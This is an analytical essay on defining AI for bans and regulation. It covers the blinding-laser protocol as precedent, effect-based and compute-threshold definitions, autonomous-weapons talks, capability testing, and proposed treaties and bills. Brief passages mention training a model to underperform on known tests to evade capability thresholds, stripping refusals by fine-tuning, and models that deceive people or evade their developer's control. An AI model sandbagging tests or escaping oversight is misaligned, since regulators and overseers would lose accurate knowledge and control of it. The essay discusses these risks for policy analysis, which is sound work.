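Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* goes further and states that blinding lasers "have never been produced or used in armed conflict", even by states outside the protocol. The group campaigned for the ban and was presenting it as a model for a treaty on autonomous weapons, so its account deserves some caution. Companies had built prototypes. In the early 1980s Britain had put a laser called the Laser Dazzle Sight on warships, which Doswald-Beck counts as the only blinding laser deployed. Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding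 Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, relays the ICRC's account of an American soldier in the Gulf War who was looking through a rangefinder when a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded him. The ICRC called him one of the first victims of a blinding laser weapon, but the flash could also have come from another rangefinder.

Later accusations have involved similar uncertainty. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers from near China's base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen, which China denied. In 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese ship of temporarily blinding some of its crew with a green laser. China replied that its sailors had used hand-held devices to measure the other ship's distance and speed and to signal directions. Neither complaint alleged permanent blindness, and neither incident took place in a war, so even if the accusations were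 true, they did not show that China broke Article 1.

Dazzlers remain legal, although some commanders have been wary of them. When US Marines took experimental lasers to Somalia in January 1995, their commander, Anthony Zinni, refused to let the Marines dazzle anyone. Arkin reports that they used one of the lasers to disperse a crowd by shining a spot of light on a man's chest.

Armies have also begun to use lasers against objects. International Business Times' *The Is U.S. Using Lasers As Part Of Its Air Defense* (2026) reported that, in August 2026, officials said the American military had shot down three drug cartel drones with lasers near the Texas border. A laser that can bring down a drone may be far more dangerous to an eye than the cancelled LCMS was. The protocol still permits such a laser because it was designed to destroy drones, but its users must take precautions to protect people's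 sight.

### Why the ban has held

One explanation is that armies gave up little. Peters points out that a blinding laser needs a direct line of sight, and that smoke and dust weaken the beam. The operator also can't easily tell whether the beam has hit anyone. By 1995 the United States had spent more than $400 million on such weapons without fully fielding any system. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

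Some soldiers disagreed that blinding lasers had little military value. American military studies had called them "highly effective force multipliers", and the army planned to buy about 2,500 LCMS weapons. It signed a production contract the day before Perry announced his new policy, which suggests that the lasers' low value was not obvious. They had some value, but little enough for political leaders to overrule the weapon's supporters.

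The United States also had reason to fear the weapon in other hands. The ICRC warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. The Marine Corps acknowledged in a document that Marines who used binoculars or laser rangefinders against an enemy with such weapons would risk permanent blindness. An army that relies heavily on optics has more to lose if everyone owns blinding lasers. This helps explain why Washington changed sides after the Chinese weapon went on sale, but not why poorer armies with little optical equipment have also gone without blinding lasers.

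Human Rights Watch gives much of the credit to stigma. The best evidence for this is that the United States cancelled the LCMS. In July 1995 the Pentagon was still defending it as a weapon against optical equipment, a use that the protocol's final text appears to exempt. Doswald-Beck took the cancellation as a sign that states were following the protocol's general aim and not just its wording, though she was writing within a year of its adoption. Zinni's orders in Somalia suggest that some officers felt a similar reluctance before the protocol existed.

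But the protocol also required armies to give up little beyond this one weapon. The United States told the conference that it would support a ban only if it could keep lasers for targeting, measuring distance and countering optical devices, and it got all of these exemptions. Stigma may explain why the Pentagon cancelled a weapon it could have tried to defend, but the major powers probably accepted the ban because they lost little by it. Human Rights Watch itself concedes that blinding lasers would not have been "a groundbreaking addition to warfare". The protocol's success is therefore weak evidence that states would obey a similar ban on a weapon they thought they needed.

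## The case for banning AI by its effects, and the objection that it acts too late

Some researchers and campaigners want AI law to follow the example of the laser protocol, which sets no technical limit. They argue that governments worry about epidemics, crippled power grids and machines that kill people no commander chose as targets, rather than about large computers themselves. They therefore want the law to name those harms and cover whatever causes them.

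A law that bans harmful effects also applies regardless of the technique used. The general rules of war don't mention AI, but according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), they already apply to autonomous weapons. Similarly, a drone that spreads nerve gas is a chemical weapon no matter what software steers it.

Supporters add that bans of this kind spare harmless technology. The ICRC notes that armies still have anti-vehicle mines, lasers for use against equipment and explosive armour-piercing ammunition, although treaties or custom forbid the versions aimed at people. Human Rights Watch said in 2015 that a ban on fully autonomous weapons would leave self-driving cars and remote-controlled drones legal. It would restrict research only if the technology could serve no other purpose or its developers explicitly intended it for such weapons.

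These precedents all involve devices built for one job. An engineer can tell whether a footstep will set off a mine or whether it takes the weight of a vehicle. The precedents are therefore a better guide to software built for weapons than to general-purpose models, whose purpose depends on the user.

### The complaint against compute

Gupta and Reddie (2026) make a detailed version of this case in *The LLM Mirage*. The mirage is the belief that a large language model (LLM), the kind of general-purpose model behind chatbots, poses more danger to national security the more computing power is used to train it. Researchers had found that models improve fairly predictably with scale, and officials already knew how to count and license chips. American officials therefore set limits in terms of chips and training operations, though the harms they warned of were biological weapons and cyberattacks.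 Gupta and Reddie write that "the proxy of compute steadily became the objective" because nobody had specified the harm.

Their first complaint is that compute limits miss weapons that need little compute. Ukraine's army runs models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest LLMs, on small computers roughly a fourteenth as powerful as a leading data-centre chip. Somebody in China has assembled Zhousidun, a set of images for training software to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. Researchers have also shown that a drug-discovery system could propose thousands of potentially lethal compounds.

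Gupta and Reddie also argue that a rule without a stated harm is easy to drop. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a framework restricting exports of advanced chips and models. Within four months it announced it would rescind the framework, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 the administration allowed sales of powerful Nvidia chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie say officials never had to show that a particular danger had receded, because the rules had not specified one.

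The Ukrainian example is strong evidence against treating compute as a measure of all military danger, but much weaker evidence against a threshold that only triggers tests of general-purpose models. The argument about political drift is plausible but hard to test. A government determined to sell chips might have rescinded a well-defined rule too, although it would have found it harder to avoid discussing weapons.

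### A definition by intent, capability and the law of war

Gupta and Reddie propose to define "AI weaponization" instead. Their definition covers AI systems that someone intentionally uses to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, or to gain "a decisive asymmetric advantage in conflict". It also covers systems that have an "objective immediate capability" to produce any of these effects, or that materially help someone achieve them.

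Digital harm includes disabling infrastructure or destroying data. Psychological harm includes large-scale propaganda and faked official messages meant to incite violence or disrupt civic life. The clause on military advantage covers a model that lets a small force neutralise a much larger opponent's ship or aircraft, even without killing anyone. A system materially helps if it cuts the skill, time or resources an attacker needs.

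The definition covers only AI whose danger is immediate or achievable with trivial changes. A model that monitors crops falls outside it if recognising tanks would require substantial retraining. This boundary is meant to protect research with both civilian and military uses.

The paper takes its approach from the law of war. Article 36 requires a review of new weapons, in which lawyers examine what a weapon does and how an army expects to use it. American firearms law instead describes a mechanism, such as a device that expels a projectile by means of an explosive. Gupta and Reddie want regulators to judge AI by its effects and expected use, so that a small targeting model can count as weaponized and a huge model with no credible misuse can fall outside the definition.

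This definition is less effect-based than the paper suggests. The words "objective immediate capability" set a capability test, which the paper applies regardless of the developer's stated intent. There is a good reason for this, since intent is hard to prove and a law that waits for proof will often act too late. But the test weakens the promise to spare harmless systems. If a hospital uses a general-purpose model to find flaws in its own network, and the model can also write working attacks on flaws that nobody has yet repaired, the model meets the definition even if the hospital never misuses it.

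The clause on military advantage is also hard to reconcile with the law of war, which lets armies seek a decisive advantage by lawful means. Military advantage can justify a wound under the rule on superfluous injury, but this definition treats it as a reason to call a system weaponized. That may be sensible for export controls, the paper's main concern, because a government can reasonably refuse to sell a rival something it would use itself. But a general ban with this wording would forbid software that armies may lawfully use.

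### Turning the definition into tests

To apply the definition, Gupta and Reddie would have testers measure how well a system performs specific dangerous tasks. For each benchmark, the designers would have to state the data, the measure of success, the test conditions, the hardware that runs the system, and what the test does not measure.

In a chemical test, evaluators would ask a model for a new toxic molecule or a workable route to making one, rather than a description of a nerve agent. They would score the answer on predicted toxicity, novelty and feasibility. In a cyber test, the system would attack deliberately flawed programs in a sealed environment while testers recorded its speed and success rate. A military test might measure how well a system finds targets in aerial images when its sensors are failing or an enemy is jamming them.

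The paper contrasts these tests with an existing benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which mostly measures hazardous knowledge. A model can answer detailed questions about chemical ingredients but still be unable to plan a synthesis. The new tests would measure something closer to the harm, though a predicted toxicity score is still far from a measure of actual casualties.

Gupta and Reddie propose testing chips and datasets as well as finished models. A chip maker that wanted an export licence would give evaluators limited access to its new hardware, and a company with a large private dataset would supply a representative sample. Academics and other trusted researchers would then build the best algorithms they could with both. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, would design the benchmarks, and a secure public computing facility would run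 them. If mid-range chips turned out to be enough for automated hacking, the Commerce Department would have to change its thresholds.

This scheme would keep compute thresholds but set them using test results. Testers would choose which capabilities to look for based on the harm. A regulator would still make most decisions by looking at a score.

### Weapons whose effects nobody can predict

Arms control deals with AI most directly in the talks on autonomous weapons, which states have held since 2013 under the convention that produced the laser protocol. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) reports that most states would describe an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage a target without further human intervention. This description is based on how the weapon works, and it covers some old technology. The ICRC,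 which uses much the same wording, counts mines and the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles as autonomous weapons.

The ICRC proposed in 2021 that states ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. The ban would cover weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and any autonomous weapon designed or used to apply force against people. States would limit the remaining weapons' targets, the area and duration of an attack, and use near civilians. People would also have to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off.

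The ban on unpredictable weapons builds on an older rule against indiscriminate weapons, meaning those that an army can't aim at a specific military target or whose effects it can't limit. An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a stored profile, such as the shape and heat of an armoured vehicle. The person who activates it doesn't know which object it will strike, or exactly when and where. If the software keeps learning after activation, the pattern it responds to may change as well. The ICRC calls the use of a weapon that nobody can understand or predict "tantamount to blind firing". It has similar doubts about complex swarms, whose behaviour a commander could forecast only as probabilities.

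This proposal avoids much of the timing problem by counting uncertainty against the weapon, though uncertainty usually makes a harmful effect harder to prove. A reviewer only has to show that the army can't say with reasonable certainty what the weapon will do. The reviewer doesn't have to wait for civilian deaths, or even show that the weapon would probably cause them.

The reviewer still needs technical evidence, such as how often the system strikes the wrong object and in what surroundings. The ICRC gives no acceptable error rate, and the reviewer must largely judge what "sufficiently" means. The ICRC would also require a new review whenever learning changes how the weapon selects or engages targets. Reviews of a system that learns continuously might therefore not stay valid for long.

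The ban on autonomous weapons that target people is more definite, because it depends on the target rather than the quality of a prediction. The ICRC argues that a person's legal status can change too quickly for a stored profile to reflect. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected at once, but may look much the same to a sensor.

### What states agreed and disagreed on

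The two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, had growing support by 2024. But states failed that year to agree even on a working description of these weapons. Russia and Türkiye wanted a definition before any discussion of regulation, while most others thought a rough characterisation would be enough.

The official talks concern "lethal" autonomous weapons, but a majority of states preferred to drop that word. According to Palayer and Bruun, many of these states argued that lethality depends on a weapon's use and effects, whereas the talks needed a term for its design. They also noted that such a weapon can injure people or destroy property without killing anyone. So states that wanted strict rules on effects chose to keep effects out of the description of the category. This seems sensible, because the description determines which weapons a reviewer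 must examine, and it would be awkward if the reviewer had to know the result of an attack first.

States agreed more on the ban itself. Most, though not Russia, accepted that a weapon is unlawful if nobody can reasonably anticipate or control its effects. They disagreed about weapons whose behaviour nobody can explain afterwards or trace to a responsible person. The ICRC, Austria, Mexico and Pakistan, among others, wanted to ban these too. The United States objected that such a ban confused obeying the law with the conduct needed to obey it.

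The difference could determine whether many machine-learning systems are banned. A weapon that picks the correct target in almost every trial, for reasons its engineers can't reconstruct, might pass a rule that requires only predictable effects but would fail one that also requires an explanation.

States also disagreed about other limits. New Zealand and Pakistan wanted to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians and allow them to target only objects. Germany, Israel and Britain replied that the lawfulness of an attack depends on its context, so no such limit should apply everywhere.

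### The 2026 Review Conference

UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked in 2024 for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. The convention's Review Conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the 128 parties decide by consensus and that the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers the weapons.

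The Stop Killer Robots headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests that a large majority is on the other side, but JURIST describes the same 98 states more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the mandate changed in its last drafts. The newsletter favours a treaty, and its account relies partly on what delegates reportedly said in closed meetings. At about two in the morning on the final day, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

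Government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended this as "a significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The result is poor evidence against effect-based wording, because the states that blocked the mandate were resisting new binding rules in general. But it does weaken the comparison with blinding lasers. The ICRC writes that the most successful bans came before armies had fielded the weapon, and gives explosive bullets and blinding lasers as examples. Only the lasers fit that pattern, since soldiers had already faced explosive bullets in the American Civil War. Autonomous weapons don't fit it either, because the ICRC itself says armies already use them against missiles, radars and warships.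 A treaty would therefore require some of those armies to change what they do.

### A ban that nobody survives to enforce

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. Some campaigners want to ban it because they fear it could cause human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), a corporate lawyer who writes as Katalina objected to how they describe what should be banned. If a law identifies the forbidden system only by the extinction it causes, no system meets the definition until everyone is dead, when there is no court or regulator to enforce the law and no company to fine.

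Ordinary law is full of vague terms, but Katalina thinks it can tolerate them because society survives a court's mistakes, even one as unjust as confusing murder with manslaughter. She also expects companies to treat a vague ban as multinationals treat tax law, obeying its words while defeating much of its purpose, and to treat fines as a business expense. She would prefer strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, for building systems with specified precursor capabilities, such as the ability to copy themselves without human help.

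The objection defeats a rule that applies only after extinction, but few people seem to have proposed one. Even the slogan Katalina criticises is about risk, since it refers to AI that "could lead to" extinction. When a commenter replied that most proposals for a ban limit training compute or chips, she agreed that her claim was probably too broad. She had meant the language campaigners use, and what happens when a lawmaker asks them for specifics.

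Some proposals to ban AI by its effects do give specifics. A commenter on *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* describes a proposal to ban training any model that has more than 10^12 parameters, uses more than 10^25 FLOP or is likely to score above 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which leading models had already passed that score. The commenter accepts that these limits may be too strict and prefers to err on that side. But none of the limits refers to extinction, so the harm has become the motive for the ban and no longer defines what it covers.

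Precise rules can also miss their purpose. Another commenter says the American ban on assault weapons depended largely on a rifle's military appearance and left more powerful hunting rifles legal. A third, who works in Tokyo, doubts that vague rules must favour the companies. The commenter says Japan's tax authority penalises firms that violate the spirit of the law, and isn't bound by its own published guidance when a firm exploits a loophole in bad faith. This answers the worry about clever lawyers but doesn't explain how an authority would recognise a dangerous system in time.

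### Four ways to act before the harm

The most natural reply is to ban systems that are likely to cause the harm. Laws often do this, and the EU's AI Act already does it for some manipulative systems. The ICRC likewise judges new weapons by their foreseeable effects. A weapons reviewer knows the weapon's design and roughly how soldiers will use it, but an estimate for a general-purpose model has to start with what the model can do, then consider who can use it and how well the safeguards work.

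Effect-based law therefore still uses capability tests, but as evidence of likely harm. A developer who keeps a dangerous model in a sealed laboratory would still break a law that bans the capability, but under a law that bans likely harm, the developer could argue that the seal makes harm unlikely. Supporters of effect-based law can reasonably count this as an advantage. However, the regulator has to win that argument before the harm occurs, using estimates that Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable.

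A law that bans AI according to its developer's purpose doesn't require a forecast of harm. A prosecutor could show that somebody trained a model on pictures of destroyers in order to sink such ships, without measuring how good the model is. But no AI company intends human extinction, so a purpose test could cover these companies only by referring to something they do intend, such as building a system that surpasses people at most tasks. The law would then have to describe that capability.

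Liability for attempts has the same limit. Someone who tries to poison a city can be guilty of a crime even if nobody dies, and in many legal systems even if the method could never have worked. A court could therefore convict a person who asked a chatbot for help with the plan, whether or not the chatbot was competent at chemistry. But this rule forbids an act by a user and leaves the model legal. It also does not cover a developer who causes a disaster by accident. Lawmakers could punish recklessness instead, but then a court would have to decide how dangerous the model was, which again requires evidence of its abilities.

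They could also reverse the burden of proof, somewhat as the ICRC does for unpredictable weapons. A commenter on Katalina's post suggested treating every system as AGI unless its developer can verify that it cannot be AGI, for example by using only a narrow dataset, such as protein structures, or by keeping within a limit on compute. Someone replied that, by the same logic, a glass of tap water would count as a nuclear weapon until its owner proved otherwise. That is a little unfair, because a legislature could easily exempt whole classes of harmless software. But the rule would still depend on a test of capability, which the developer would have to show the system fails.

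### Counting deaths and dollars

California tried to define the harm more exactly in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). The act's term "catastrophic risk" covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Harm at these thresholds is far below extinction, so courts, regulators and insurers would still exist afterwards.

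The definition also requires the model to have done at least one of these things in the incident: given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight; done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The Act applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would not cover a small model that contributed to a thousand deaths.

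SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, but it does not ban models that pose such risks. A legislature could use its definition of catastrophic risk in a ban, but a developer would then need to know before release whether the ban covered a model. The obvious way to find out is to test whether the model helps with weapons, hacks or tries to escape control.

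The numbers would still add something to those tests, because a model might give useful help with a weapon that is unlikely to hurt more than a few people, and the Act would not call that a catastrophic risk. But to apply the figure in advance, someone has to estimate how many people would misuse the model, how many would succeed and how many victims there would be. Two analysts could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it would contribute to more than 50 deaths.

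## The case for defining AI by computing power or tested capability

The main attraction of a technical definition is that people can apply it without forecasting a disaster. Analysts who disagree about how many people a model might kill can still agree on how much computation went into training it, and often on how it scored in a test. A company can therefore work out whether the law applies to it, and a regulator can check the answer. But computation and test scores are only proxies for harm, and critics and defenders disagree about how much that matters.

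### Estimating a model's training compute

Nobody has to count the operations one at a time. For the kind of network behind most large language models, engineers use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. To predict the next token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The training program then works backwards from the error to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations.

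Training a model with 200 billion parameters takes about 1.2 × 10^12 operations per token. The amount of training text determines whether the model crosses the European threshold of 10^25 operations, or the threshold of 10^26 in California's law and the revoked American order.

| Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 8 trillion | 9.6 × 10^24 | Below both thresholds |
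| 9 trillion | 1.08 × 10^25 | Above 10^25 |
| 80 trillion | 9.6 × 10^25 | Above 10^25, below 10^26 |
| 90 trillion | 1.08 × 10^26 | Above both thresholds |

For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is between the two thresholds.

An outsider can reach a similar total from the hardware. Heim and Koessler multiply a chip's speed by the time it runs and by the number of chips. A realistic estimate must be lower than that product because chips spend part of the time waiting for data. At 40 percent of top speed, 10,000 of the A100 chips in their example would need about 100 days for the run with nine trillion tokens. A regulator who knew a developer had rented that many chips for that long could question a much lower reported total.

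The formula can also overstate the computing power needed to train models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. Using the full trillion in the formula would give 1.2 × 10^26 and place the model above both.

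The law also has to say which training counts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by the Institute for Law and AI, notes that there is no agreed standard and that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run. Among the big models Heim and Koessler knew of, fine-tuning added at most about 14 percent more compute. That much would push the eight-trillion-token model in the table over the European threshold, but the more usual one percent would not.

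Heim and Koessler don't think the exact method of counting compute is critical, because developers were increasing pre-training compute about fourfold every year at the time. Their view is reasonable if crossing the threshold means notifying a regulator and running some tests. It would work poorly for a criminal ban, where a 14 percent difference in the count could decide whether somebody had committed an offence.

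### Why compute works as a filter

The argument that compute indicates danger depends on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and a model's errors. As developers add compute, data and parameters, the errors shrink at a fairly predictable rate. The institute's article distinguishes this technical measure from capability, meaning success at concrete tasks, which also rises with compute but less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and scores then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 training operations.

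Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring. If a test gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, a model can improve for a long time without gaining a point. According to the institute's article, however, all-or-nothing measures are often the ones people care about, such as whether a driverless car crashes.

Sudden jumps in ability make compute a worse guide to any particular ability, but they also give regulators a reason to use it. If new abilities appear without warning in larger models, nobody can list all the dangerous ones in advance, and a capability-based definition covers only those its drafters thought of. A compute threshold subjects the largest models to closer examination even if nobody has yet imagined what is wrong with them. This seems the best argument for a compute threshold, provided that crossing it triggers only closer examination.

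Another advantage is timing, since a developer that has chosen the number of parameters and tokens can notify a regulator before training begins.

The cost of training a model rises with the compute used. The nine-trillion-token run above would take 24 million chip-hours, or $48 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Few university laboratories or small companies spend that much on one model, so most would fall below the threshold without a separate exemption.

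Heim and Koessler add that compute thresholds are fairly hard to evade. A developer can stay below one by training with less compute, but if the architecture and training method stay the same, the model will usually be weaker and less risky. A developer might evade a capability test without this loss by training the model to do badly on a known set of questions while leaving its other abilities intact.

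### The objection that compute is a poor proxy

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute tracks risk, and warned that thresholds based on it could soon be obsolete. Gupta and Reddie later gave military examples of dangerous models that need very little compute. Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They call compute "only a crude proxy for model capabilities", and a cruder one for large-scale harm, and they agree that better training methods will weaken any fixed threshold over time.

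Defenders of compute thresholds reply that Hooker judged them on a task they shouldn't be given. As a first filter, a threshold only has to find the models that deserve closer scrutiny. Other measures track risk more closely, but regulators can't use them early or cheaply enough for this purpose. Heim and Koessler would leave small specialised models partly to other laws, and would not tie most AI rules to compute. A regulator could also combine a compute threshold with the number of users, which would cover a model trained with modest compute that millions of people rely on.

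This answers Hooker fairly well for triggers, but one of Heim and Koessler's own figures weakens the answer. They cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model pre-trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one pre-trained with 2 × 10^25, double the European threshold. Even a compute count that includes the later operations is likely to miss such an improvement, because those operations add so little to the total.

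The reply also does not apply to a compute ban, because it relies on a second stage in which the developer can show that the model is safe, and a ban has no such stage.

### Turning a test into a legal line

Direct capability tests avoid much of the problem of using computing power as a proxy for capability. A rule based on such tests would prohibit a small model that can design working nerve agents, however little compute its developer used, and allow a huge model that only forecasts the weather.

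To write such a definition, a drafter starts with a harm and identifies a task someone would have to complete to cause it. If the harm is a blackout, the task might be breaking into a power station's control system. Testers let the model attack a safe copy of that system, much as in Gupta and Reddie's cyber test, and the law sets a success rate above which the model is illegal or its developer takes on new duties. The drafter also has to specify who runs the test and on which version of the model.

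Whether a model crosses a capability threshold can depend on the test conditions. Suppose the law sets the threshold at a 50 percent chance of breaking into a system, and a model succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts. With one attempt, the model is well below the threshold. With twenty independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent, which puts it above the threshold. A real attacker may well be able to try twenty times, so allowing twenty attempts is probably more realistic, but the law has to specify how many to allow.

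Testers must also decide how to handle refusals. Developers train many models to decline dangerous requests, so a model may fail a test only because it refuses the task. Anyone with a copy of the parameters can often remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning. Testers should therefore use a version without refusals if the definition is based on what a model can do, but they might test the version on sale if the law concerns what the public can get from a service.

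Some tests instead measure how much a model helps a person. To test whether a model makes biological weapons easier to produce, researchers might ask two groups of beginners to complete a harmless laboratory procedure that needs similar skills, and give only one group the model. If each group has 50 people, and 10 percent succeed without the model and 30 percent with it, the model seems to add 20 percentage points. But with groups this small, the 95 percent margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 35 points. If the legal limit were 15 points, the experiment wouldn't settle whether the model had crossed it. A larger trial would narrow the range but take longer.

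Definitions in legislation tend to be much less specific than this. US Senate bill S. 2604, as reproduced by Bill Sponsor, describes artificial general intelligence as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The definition includes no test, and "potential" might cover a system that has not yet performed at that level. The exact boundary matters little here because the provision only calls for a report. A company facing prosecution under such a definition would need to know which tasks count and which humans the system is compared with.

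### Why the result arrives late

Developers cannot usefully test a model before training because its parameters are close to random numbers. They can extrapolate from smaller models, but sudden jumps in capability make these forecasts unreliable and make compute attractive as a filter. Heim and Koessler therefore exclude capability tests as a first filter, at least for now.

Testing a model only after it is built does little damage under a law that regulates sales, because the developer can still keep the model off the market. But if the law bans creating the model, the developer has already broken it by the time a test shows that the model is illegal, and somebody could copy or steal the file containing the model's parameters.

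Regulators could reduce the delay by requiring developers to pause training at intervals and test the unfinished model. If they tested each time total compute grew by a fifth, a model found to have a dangerous ability would usually be only slightly past the prohibited level. The developer would then have to stop training and delete the latest version. This is probably the most practical form of capability ban, although it uses a compute count to decide when to test.

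Even tests of a finished model can miss some of its capabilities. Passing a test shows only that the testers didn't get the model to do the task with the tools and time they had. Someone may later connect it to better software or find a better way to instruct it, and it might then succeed. A legal definition can allow for this by covering models that someone could easily improve to the forbidden level, but then testers also have to judge what counts as an easy improvement.

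### A treaty that forbids large training runs

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. The book came with a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a report with a closely related draft, defines artificial superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks and proposes postponing its creation, potentially for decades.

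The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition is based on capability, but the capability is the power to cause a particular harm. No tester could safely check whether a system meets the definition. The treaty doesn't depend on such a test, because its working rules apply to computing power and chips.

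States would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. They would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, and smaller runs would need no oversight. Training Llama 3.1 took about 38 times the permitted maximum. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would reach the limit after about 830 billion tokens.

The limit for post-training is lower, at 10^23 operations. The draft also counts any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training. Without this rule, a developer could spend another 10^24 operations improving one of today's leading models, which are already far above the limit.

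The draft also covers number formats. Chips can perform more operations per second with shorter, less precise numbers, so a developer might argue that each such operation should count for less. The draft uses either the actual number of operations or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. Operations on numbers shorter than 16 bits therefore still count in full, and those on longer numbers count for more.

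The chip limit supports the training limit. It would place any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, under international supervision. Owners could keep smaller clusters without monitoring. The limit is twice the number of chips the book describes as clearly safe. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would need about two years to reach the training limit of 10^24 operations. At a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, they would need about five years. But they could reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 in about a week at full speed, so the chip limit does much more to prevent forbidden runs than unreported ones.

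Under the draft, if a developer breaks the limits without authorisation from a new international agency, states must assume that it aims to create superintelligence. This assumption would be false for most developers, such as one that used 2 × 10^24 operations to train a translation model. But it means that prosecutors don't have to prove intent. It also avoids the problem with a ban that defines AI by extinction, because the offence is complete as soon as the number of operations passes the limit.

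Supporters of this ceiling need a different argument from Heim and Koessler's. These supporters accept that the limit will stop many harmless models because they think missing one dangerous model would be so much worse. The 2025 report discusses how governments should respond even if the chance of extinction is "only" 10 percent, as some experts estimate. That is equivalent to about 800 million expected deaths, and a long delay to useful software looks like a small loss by comparison, if the ban would remove much of the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny will think the rule prohibits ordinary products for no good reason. The two sides could therefore disagree about the treaty even if they agreed completely on how well compute predicts capability.

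### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, uses a wider mix of tests. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some employees of leading AI companies supported the bill but that it had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

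According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Building or deploying either kind would be permanently illegal.

The bill also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by a list of six. The list includes the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)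 also lists the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

Separately, the bill would pause the development of systems that take 10^25 or more operations to train. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell systems that meet the same threshold.

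| Clause | Kind of test | What someone has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Beats humans in most domains or tasks | Capability | Scores against a chosen group of people on a chosen list of tasks |
| Can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment | Capability to cause a named harm | A forecast, since nobody can run the test |
| Has a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence | Proxy for a future capability | A theory of how superintelligence would arise |
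| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Capability | The speed of research with and without the system |
| Can get around restrictions to hack | Capability | Success against protected computers |
| Can "uplift" the design of weapons | Capability, as help to a person | What people achieve with and without the system |
| Can deceive humans | Capability | Whether people believe its false statements |
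| Can modify its own functions | Capability, close to a design feature | What the system can change in itself |
| Takes 10^25 or more operations to train | Compute threshold | A count |

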